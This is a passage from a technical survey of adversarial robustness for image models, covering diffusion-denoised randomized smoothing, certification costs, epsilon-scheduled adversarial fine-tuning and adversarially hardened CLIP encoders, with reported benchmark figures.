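On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser comes within four points of a classifier trained on noise. On ImageNet, the gap is 12 points at radius 0.25 and 25 points at radius 1.0. The black-box results on CIFAR-10 at the two larger radii mean little, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would certify 10% of the images at any radius.

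Salman and colleagues also put a denoiser in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing what models the services ran. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each picture, at σ = 0.25. With so few copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.375 at the usual confidence level, even if the service returns the same label for every copy.

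### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues needed about 51 hours on four GPUs to train a denoiser for the ImageNet ResNet-50, and they trained a separate one for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using diffusion models that other people had already trained. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise, which it learns to do by recovering training pictures from noisy versions of them.

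The two methods add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds it to the full-strength picture, whereas a diffusion model also fades the picture. At step t, the model expects

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where α_t falls towards zero as t rises. Multiplying the smoothing input x + η by √α_t gives the right amount of picture, with noise of variance α_tσ². The diffusion model expects noise of variance 1 − α_t. Setting the two equal gives

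$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

One diffusion model handles every noise level. The defender looks up the step whose α_t matches the noise level, scales the noisy picture and runs the denoiser. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range of 0 to 1, so a noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0. The matching step is the one where α_t = 0.5, which gives the picture and the noise equal weight.

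A diffusion model generates a picture over hundreds of steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues ran only one step on each noisy copy and used the model's estimate of the clean picture. The result is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, whereas the full process produces sharp details that may not have been there.

For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier that scores 88.6% on clean pictures by itself. They certified 1,000 test pictures. The column for radius 0 shows accuracy with no attack.

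| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the limit of 3.2σ. Papers usually report the best figure in each column, but an operator has to choose one row. Choosing σ = 1.0 gives some protection at radius 3.0 but lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 21 points.

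At radius 0.5, the 71.1% result beat the previous best by 14 percentage points and the 2020 denoisers by 38. Much of the gain over noise training probably comes from the larger classifier, because ResNet-50, the usual network in earlier work, has only 26 million parameters. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a large vision transformer, about the size of BEiT-large, trained on noisy images. The transformer certified 70.2% at radius 0.5 and 51.8% at 1.0, both within three points of the diffusion system, and it beat that system at 2.0 and 3.0.

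The CIFAR-10 results also depend on extra data. Carlini and colleagues reached 76.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 32.1% at 1.0 with a classifier pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 lowered these figures to 70.6% and 26.1%. Fine-tuning that second classifier on denoised pictures made up for the missing data, raising the figures to 76.7% and 36.4%.

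Diffusion models also seem to remove noise better than custom denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each with a different range of noise. At σ = 0.5, the classifier scored 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

### Adapting the classifier to denoised pictures

Denoised pictures still differ from the clean ones that the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, derive the difference in a few lines. The diffusion model makes an estimate û of the noise u and subtracts it. Substituting this into the formula for x_t gives

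$$\hat{x} = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(u - \hat{u}) = x + \sigma\,(u - \hat{u}),$$

where the last step uses the matching rule above. The error in the denoised picture is thus σ times the error in the noise estimate. It grows with σ for two reasons, since heavier noise also makes the original harder to guess. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the average distance between clean and denoised versions rose steadily with the noise level.

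At high noise, the denoiser may produce a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination and suggest it is why their system falls behind at large radii. It also causes a problem when fine-tuning on all the denoised pictures, because the classifier has to learn to answer "dog" for pictures that no longer show a dog.

Jang and colleagues designed a method called FT-CADIS to avoid this. For each training picture, it works as follows:

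1. Make several noisy copies and denoise them (four for CIFAR-10, two for ImageNet).
2. Keep the copies that the current classifier still labels correctly, and treat the rest as hallucinated. If none pass, keep the one with the highest score for the correct class.
3. Train the classifier on the copies kept.
4. If every copy passed, also search near each one for a small change that misleads the classifier, and train on the worst case.

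The classifier selects copies again at each training step, so it can accept more as it improves. The selection rule is crude because the classifier may also fail on a picture that is merely blurred. In tests on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the selection mattered most in step 4. When that step was applied to every picture, accuracy fell to 11.2%. Dropping the selection in step 3 lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 1.3 points and raised clean accuracy by four points.

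FT-CADIS does change the classifier, though on ImageNet it trains only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the total. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0 and 39.4% at 2.0. This is barely higher than Carlini and colleagues' result at radius 0.5 but ten points higher at 2.0, with a classifier less than a third the size. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 80.3% at radius 0.25, 39.9% at 1.0 and 23.5% at 1.5. The best noise-trained classifier in the comparison did better at radius 1.5, reaching 30.4%.

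Hedayatnia and colleagues do nearly the opposite and train on the hardest cases. For each training picture, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the result. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 54% to 64%, compared with 59% for fine-tuning on random denoised pictures. At radius 3.0, it raised accuracy from 13% to 29%, compared with 22% for random fine-tuning. They certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each figure could be off by nearly ten points. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, their method reached 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 57.0% and 42.8% for random fine-tuning.

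Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, even when the method is the same. For an unmodified ResNet-110 behind the same diffusion model, Jang and colleagues report 30.9% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while Hedayatnia and colleagues report 23.0%. They used different numbers of noise samples and different test images.

Deng and colleagues freeze the pretrained network and train a small adapter on noisy pictures instead of using a denoiser. They add the adapter's output to the network's internal features and train a new final layer to classify the sum. On ImageNet, their larger model certified 75.4% at radius 0.5 and 65.1% at 1.0. Their CIFAR-10 figures are too high to compare with anyone else's. They report 92.8% at radius 1.0, where FT-CADIS reached 39.9% with the same type of classifier. Adding the noise after enlarging the small pictures would produce figures like this,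 because the classifier could average the noise away, and a radius of 1.0 would correspond to only about 0.14 in the original picture.

### What the robustness costs

Carlini and colleagues call their robustness free because they trained nothing, but running the system still takes far more computation than running the classifier alone, which gives an answer in one run. Each noisy copy passes through both the denoiser and the classifier, so a certificate takes about 20,000 network runs on ImageNet and 200,000 on CIFAR-10.

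On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 copies a second on an A100 GPU, or two minutes per certificate. On ImageNet, they report a delay of 1.5 seconds per picture, with 32 pictures in a batch. Taken literally, that would mean over four hours per certificate. Jang and colleagues measured about four minutes on eight smaller GPUs, so the 1.5 seconds may be for the whole batch. At four minutes each on eight GPUs, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take three years of GPU time, which helps explain why researchers certify so few. An operator who only needs an answer can take a vote over perhaps ten copies, but that is far too few for a useful certificate. If the classifier's weights change, p changes too, and the old certificates are no longer valid unless someone can bound the change in p.

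The method also needs a trained denoiser. The ImageNet diffusion model is larger than the classifier it protects, and the method is easy to set up only where a good diffusion model already exists for the same kind of data.

Accuracy on unaltered pictures also falls. In the table above, BEiT-large drops from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Hallucination by the denoiser causes part of this loss. It can also lead the system to certify a wrong answer, because a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. For example, if the denoiser turns most noisy copies of a dog into cats, the system can certify "cat" with a large radius.

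More careful denoising can reduce the loss of accuracy, but it takes more computation. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps. At σ = 1.0, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and steers the diffusion model towards the input over 20 steps, tracking how much each step reveals about the input so that the guarantee still holds. On 250 ImageNet pictures at σ = 1.5, the best version classified 46.8% correctly without abstaining, compared with 38.4% for a single step. An existing multi-step method without steering got 45.6%, so steering added little. At σ = 1.0, the single step did best.

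All these systems guarantee robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. The guarantee extends to ℓ∞ because a change of at most ε in each of d coordinates has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, but this means the required ℓ2 radius grows with image size. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the required radius is 0.43, and FT-CADIS certifies 71.8%. De Palma obtained 64.4% with certified training, though FT-CADIS had a much larger pretrained classifier and its guarantee is only probabilistic. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74, and FT-CADIS certifies at most 24.2% even at the smaller radius of 1.5, well below De Palma's 35.8%. For ImageNet at 4/255, the limit RobustBench uses, the radius would have to be about 6.1, but with 10,000 samples and σ = 1.0, no certificate can reach much beyond 3.2.

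### Models trained for certification

Retrofitted systems now do about as well under ℓ2 attacks as classifiers trained on noise, when the classifiers are of similar quality. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second and third rows give results that Deng and colleagues list for other researchers' methods. DMAE is a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct images from noisy, partly hidden versions.

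| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, unchanged classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Large transformer trained on noise | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| DMAE, large | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, FT-CADIS | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Deng and colleagues, large with adapter | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 100 pictures | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

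The unchanged classifier is competitive at radius 0.5 but clearly worse from 1.0 onwards. DMAE has the highest figure at 2.0, about two points above FT-CADIS, which uses a much smaller classifier but also needs the large denoiser.

Robustness gained from noise during pretraining can also survive ordinary fine-tuning. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them only on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 10.1% after clean pretraining, 21.6% after pretraining at a single noise level, and 71.4% after pretraining on a mixture of clean pictures and several noise levels. Their best result at that radius was 80.1%, about the same as FT-CADIS. They also report 98.0% clean accuracy, apparently for the network without smoothing, since the smoothed version scored 90.2%.

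Recent work has also tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Other researchers avoid sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance r changes the output score by at most Kr, the answer stays the same within a radius of the score divided by K. A tester can bound K for any network by multiplying the bounds for its layers, but for an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds a network from operations that never increase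 distances, so that K is 1. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and it shifts features sideways instead of using the convolutions found in other image networks. The certificate holds with certainty and needs only one run of the network.

Earlier networks of this type were small, mostly under 32 million parameters, and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy over those earlier networks by up to eight points at radius 1.0. The matrices have to stay orthogonal throughout training, so the method can't be applied to an ordinary pretrained classifier.

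## Adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary image models

Adversarial fine-tuning takes extra computation only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before, whereas putting a denoiser in front of a classifier slows down every query. However, fine-tuning gives no certificate of robustness, and the results of tests and proofs done before fine-tuning may no longer hold.

### Early evidence that pretraining helps

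In 2018, He and colleagues argued that pretraining mostly speeds up later training and, on large datasets, does not improve final accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that it can improve robustness. They adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for five epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a network adversarially trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. These gains came from adversarial pretraining, which few public models have had. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness.

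Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, had better results with ordinary pretraining. They pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, for example by training them to predict how far a picture had been rotated. They then adversarially fine-tuned the networks on the same pictures with labels. The ranges below cover three pretraining tasks.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Epochs of fine-tuning |
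|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
| Ordinary | 85.2–86.7% | 50.4–51.0% | 45–60 |
| Adversarial | 84.5–86.0% | 49.6–51.1% | 46–50 |

Ordinary pretraining did about as well as adversarial pretraining on every measure in the table, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the benefits of adversarial pretraining. The epoch counts do not include pretraining.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed replacing adversarial training from scratch with a short adversarial fine-tune of an ordinary model. They noticed that in long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Their fine-tuning therefore lasts only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low to preserve the pretrained features, then rises, and then falls quickly before the model can overfit.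 On CIFAR-10, this gave 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

### Why later methods started from robust models

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class. Many practical tasks have far fewer, and on those an ordinary starting model did much worse than a robust one. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 for 60 epochs from three starting points. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

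| Starting weights | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Ordinary pretrained | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust pretrained | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Compared with starting from random weights, starting from the robust model added 23 points of robust accuracy on birds, and starting from the ordinary model added 16. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that robust pretraining is indispensable is therefore too strong. But the robust model was clearly the better choice, and Liu and colleagues designed their method, TWINS, to preserve its robustness.

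TWINS relies on batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal features using their mean and standard deviation. It trains two copies of the network with shared weights. One copy rescales with the statistics saved from pretraining, and the other with statistics from the current batch. Each copy processes half of every batch of adversarial examples, and TWINS updates the shared weights to reduce both losses. Only the second copy is used after training.

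TWINS beat plain adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust model by an average of 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. Both accuracies fell when Liu and colleagues replaced the saved statistics with zeros and ones. This suggests that the statistics hold useful information about robust features, information that an ordinary model lacks.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also relies on a robustly pretrained model. Its method, robust linear initialization (RoLI), first trains a new final layer adversarially with everything else frozen, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole model. The first step fails on ordinary features, where it gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. Other methods that train only a small share of the weights stayed below 20% on Caltech256 when they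 started from an ordinary model. Full fine-tuning did best from that start, probably because the fragile features have to change.

Later results are more favorable to ordinary models. *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) covers 12 tasks and attributes the benefit of pretraining to higher clean accuracy rather than to robustness carried over from the original task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 1,440 combinations of pretrained model, dataset, loss and fine-tuning method, averaging accuracy over clean images, natural corruptions and attacks in three norms. Ordinary supervised pretraining did best when fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 epochs, but robust pretraining did best when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or updated only the final layer.

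That comparison is not quite even, because all five robust models were trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, whereas some of the ordinary ones were also trained on a much larger version. The average also includes clean accuracy, which tends to be high in ordinary models.

### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues looked more closely at what goes wrong when adversarial fine-tuning starts from an ordinary model. They fine-tuned six non-robust models on Caltech256 and on sets of aircraft, cars, birds and dogs. Two were transformers (ViT and Swin), two were convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50), and two were a ViT and a ConvNeXt from CLIP, which trains models to match pictures with captions. Each run lasted 50 epochs, with seven attack steps per training update and ten in testing.

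Suboptimal transfer is one term for cases where adversarial fine-tuning leaves clean accuracy well below what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. Even with a weak attacker (ε = 1/255), clean accuracy fell by as much as 14%.

Validation accuracy starts to rise in the first epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, but in adversarial fine-tuning it may stay near chance for much of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy passed 5%. At 4/255, the delay was about 10 epochs on Caltech256, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. A model that starts late has less time to learn the task, and longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. Some of that correlation follows from how the delay is defined, because a run that never passes 5% must end with low accuracy.

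The loss curves for Swin on cars suggest that the cause may be a conflict, near the pretrained weights, between lowering the loss on clean pictures and lowering it on adversarial ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. With ε fixed at 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stayed almost as high.

### Raising ε gradually

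The remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and introduces the attack gradually. If ε_g is the target perturbation size, the trainer uses ε(t) = α(t)ε_g at epoch t, where

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[4pt] 1 & t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, ε stays at zero for the first 12 epochs, rises to 1.6/255 by epoch 22, and reaches the target at epoch 37. They chose both values from the hardest case, Swin on aircraft, where ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11 and the average delay with a fixed ε was about 37 epochs. They used the same values for every model and dataset. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for fixed ε, which if anything favours the fixed-ε runs.

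To compare models over the whole range of attacks, they also introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy when every perturbation size from zero to the target counts equally:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon .$$

In practice, they measured accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joined the points with straight lines. If A₀ to A₄ are the accuracies at 0 to 4/255, expected robustness is (½A₀ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + ½A₄)/4. This measure suits an operator who expects attacks of varying strength. But an attacker who can use the full ε has little reason to use less, so accuracy at ε_g matters more against that attacker.

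The table shows the results for Swin at 4/255, with the fixed-ε figure first and the scheduled figure second.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% → 73.8% | 4.8% → 32.0% | 6.1% → 53.8% |
| Cars | 60.2% → 84.7% | 29.7% → 43.2% | 44.7% → 66.4% |
| Birds | 72.3% → 82.3% | 41.9% → 41.6% | 57.6% → 63.8% |
| Caltech256 | 80.0% → 85.4% | 57.2% → 56.4% | 69.2% → 72.0% |
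| Dogs | 61.9% → 72.7% | 26.9% → 24.3% | 44.2% → 48.5% |

On aircraft, the schedule turns a useless model into a fairly good one. On birds, Caltech256 and dogs, it improves clean accuracy but slightly lowers robust accuracy at the target attack strength. The higher expected robustness on these three datasets therefore comes entirely from clean images and weaker attacks.

Over all 30 combinations of model and dataset at 4/255, the schedule raised average clean accuracy from 38% to 76% and average robust accuracy from 21% to 36%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the two CLIP models, which improved by an average of 34 points, compared with six for the other four models. The schedule improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in every case, but fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in nine. All nine were on dogs, birds or Caltech256, where fixed ε had worked reasonably well. Three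 of the differences were under a point, but ConvNeXt on dogs and ResNet-50 on Caltech256 were each 5.3 points lower with the schedule.

At 8/255, fixed ε left 11 of the 30 models with less than 5% clean accuracy. With the schedule, the worst had 42.8%. Robustness was harder to obtain, and 11 of the scheduled models still had a robust accuracy below 10%. Fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in three cases, one of them by only 0.03 points. (Ngnawé and colleagues count two.)

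### Which part of the schedule matters

Ngnawé and colleagues tried other values of T₁ and T₂ for Swin on cars. These are some of the results at 4/255.

| Schedule | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε throughout | 60.2% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| Zero until epoch 12, then full ε at once | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise from epoch 0 to 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% | 64.0% |
| Rise from epoch 12 to 37 (standard) | 84.7% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
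| Rise from epoch 12 to 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% | 67.1% |
| Rise from epoch 5 to 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| Rise from epoch 25 to 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% | 57.5% |

The gradual rise seems to matter more than the ordinary phase before it. A steady rise with no ordinary phase gives results close to those of the standard schedule, whereas a sudden jump after 12 ordinary epochs destroys what the model has learned. A late start therefore cannot fully explain suboptimal transfer, because the model in the second row had already adapted to the task before the attack began.

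The standard schedule also doesn't maximize robust accuracy. Reaching the full ε at epoch 30 instead of 37 raises robust accuracy by four points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two. Increasing ε between epochs 25 and 50 results in poor robust accuracy, probably because the model spends almost no time training at the full ε.

The exact figures for fixed ε are less certain. The 31.9% robust accuracy in this table appears as 29.7% in the main results, and the clean accuracy for the same setting at 8/255 is 13.2% in one place and 6.5% in another.

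Two alternatives did less well. One picks a random ε between zero and the target at each epoch, which directly targets expected robustness. On aircraft, it gave Swin only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, because strong attacks can occur early in training. The other raises ε steadily from the point where validation accuracy levels off until the end of training. This avoids having to choose T₁ and T₂, and it reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, close to the standard schedule.

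### How much a robust start still adds

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had been through adversarial pretraining. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for ConvNeXt at 4/255.

| Start and training | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed ε | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary, schedule | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
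| Robust, fixed ε | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Robust, schedule | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

With the schedule, the ordinary model matches or beats the robust one on clean accuracy. It is still less robust than the robust model at fixed ε, by 24 points on aircraft, 11 on cars and six on Caltech256, even though it was pretrained on more data, including the larger version of ImageNet. If a suitable robust model can be downloaded, it is therefore probably the better starting point, with a fixed ε if robust accuracy at the target is the priority. The schedule is most useful when no robust version exists.

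### The cost of generating attacks

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed the fine-tuning of Swin on Caltech256 over 40 epochs on one A100 GPU. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.3 hours, and adversarial fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.5. When they trained only the final layer, ordinary fine-tuning took 0.7 hours and adversarial fine-tuning took 12.0. Training fewer weights saves little time in adversarial fine-tuning because most of the time goes into generating the attacks.

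FGSM, the one-step attack, needs two gradient computations per update instead of eight. Training from scratch with it often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi saw this happen to a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at ε = 8/255, but to none of the models they fine-tuned at 4/255 or 8/255. In full fine-tuning, it appeared once ε reached about 12/255.

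On Caltech256 at 4/255, fine-tuning with FGSM took 24.6% of PGD's training time and lost 0.35 points of robust accuracy, averaged over four choices of which weights to train. Over five datasets, the average loss was 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Under AutoAttack, which was run on two of the datasets, the average losses were half a point or less. FGSM also shortens training for RoLI, which has two adversarial stages. On dogs at 4/255, using FGSM in both cut the time from 749 minutes to 182 and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.6%.

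All of these models started from adversarially pretrained weights, and Zhao and Bagchi credit these weights for the stability. An ordinary model might still suffer catastrophic overfitting, so anyone who fine-tunes one with FGSM should test it against PGD during training.

The schedule can also save some time, because the attack has no effect while ε is zero. Skipping the attack for the first 12 of 50 epochs avoids about a fifth of the gradient computations.

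Thorough testing may take longer than the fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues' training runs took 15 minutes to an hour on four H100 GPUs. With their ten-step attack, they could test a model at every ε from 0 to 16/255 in five minutes, but AutoAttack took at least four hours and sometimes more than 24. They ran AutoAttack only for Swin on aircraft and cars, where it lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

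### Comparison with adversarial training from scratch

Jeddi and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison that includes computing time. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 88.2% | 51.7% | 8 |
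| CIFAR-100 | From scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned | 68.2% | 23.3% | 8 |
| ImageNet | From scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use slightly different architectures, and the from-scratch accuracies are the ones Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The CIFAR-100 rows are a fairer test because they use the same architecture and training pictures. The fine-tuning times appear to leave out the ordinary pretraining, which took about 12.5 hours on CIFAR-100. Adding it brings the total to about 21 hours, a quarter of the time for training from scratch instead of a tenth. Somebody who downloads a finished model can skip the pretraining.

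The higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 may not be due to pretraining alone. Jeddi and colleagues found that long adversarial training overfits, so a from-scratch run that stopped earlier might have done better and taken less time. On ImageNet, the model trained from scratch was more robust by two points.

None of these studies makes a fully matched comparison, which would need the same architecture and data, a well-tuned from-scratch run, a strong set of attacks and a count of all the computation, including pretraining. Chen and colleagues report epochs but not training times. Liu and colleagues used the same training procedure from random and pretrained weights but don't report computing time, and 60 epochs may be too few for a network that starts from random weights. Ngnawé and colleagues have no from-scratch runs. On small datasets, training from scratch may not be a realistic alternative. The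 bird dataset has only about 30 training pictures per class, and Liu and colleagues' randomly initialised network classified 12.4% of its clean test pictures correctly.

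## CLIP hardened after training and trained adversarially from the start

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, allows a comparison on a much larger scale. Several groups have adversarially fine-tuned the finished model, and one group has adversarially trained a similar model from the start on billions of pictures. Many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder, so they inherit its weaknesses.

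### The contrastive objective

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and trained it on about 400 million pictures with captions from the web. An image encoder f turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder g turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity s_ij measures how closely the vectors for picture i and caption j point in the same direction. For a batch of N matching pairs, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, give the loss as

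$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term trains the model to find the right caption for each picture in the batch, and the second trains it to find the right picture for each caption. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss.

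To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those classes. Small differences in similarity decide the answer. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" give "dog" a probability of 99.3%. If an attacker lowers the similarity for "dog" by 0.03 and raises the one for "cat" by 0.03, the answer becomes "cat".

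LLaVA, an open system that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's image features through a small projection layer to a language model. An attacker who can distort those features can control the text. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025) tried to make LLaVA output six chosen messages, including advice to sell stocks, using ten pictures for each message. With the ordinary CLIP encoder and ε = 4/255, every attempt succeeded.

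### Fine-tuning with labels or with the original features

The two main fine-tuning methods change the image encoder and leave the text encoder alone. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022. It uses a labelled dataset, normally ImageNet, and a caption c_k for each class k. For an attacked picture x′ with correct class y, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x', y) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\,g(c_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(f(x'),\,g(c_k))/\tau}}.$$

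TeCoA applies the usual adversarial training to this loss, with captions in place of a classifier's final layer.

Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE in 2024. It needs no labels or captions, because it compares the features of the attacked picture with those that the original CLIP encoder gives for the clean one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x') - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

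The attacker may also leave the picture unchanged, so when the loss is small, the features of clean pictures also stay close to the original encoder's. A developer can therefore put a FARE encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining the rest.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compared the TeCoA and FARE attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The TeCoA attack cut the average similarity between a picture and its class caption from 0.285 to 0.120, and the FARE attack cut it to 0.170. But the FARE attack moved the picture much further from its clean version, leaving a similarity of 0.271, compared with 0.597 for TeCoA. TeCoA thus trains the encoder mostly to protect the class name, while FARE trains it to protect everything the features contain.

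### Adversarial training at web scale

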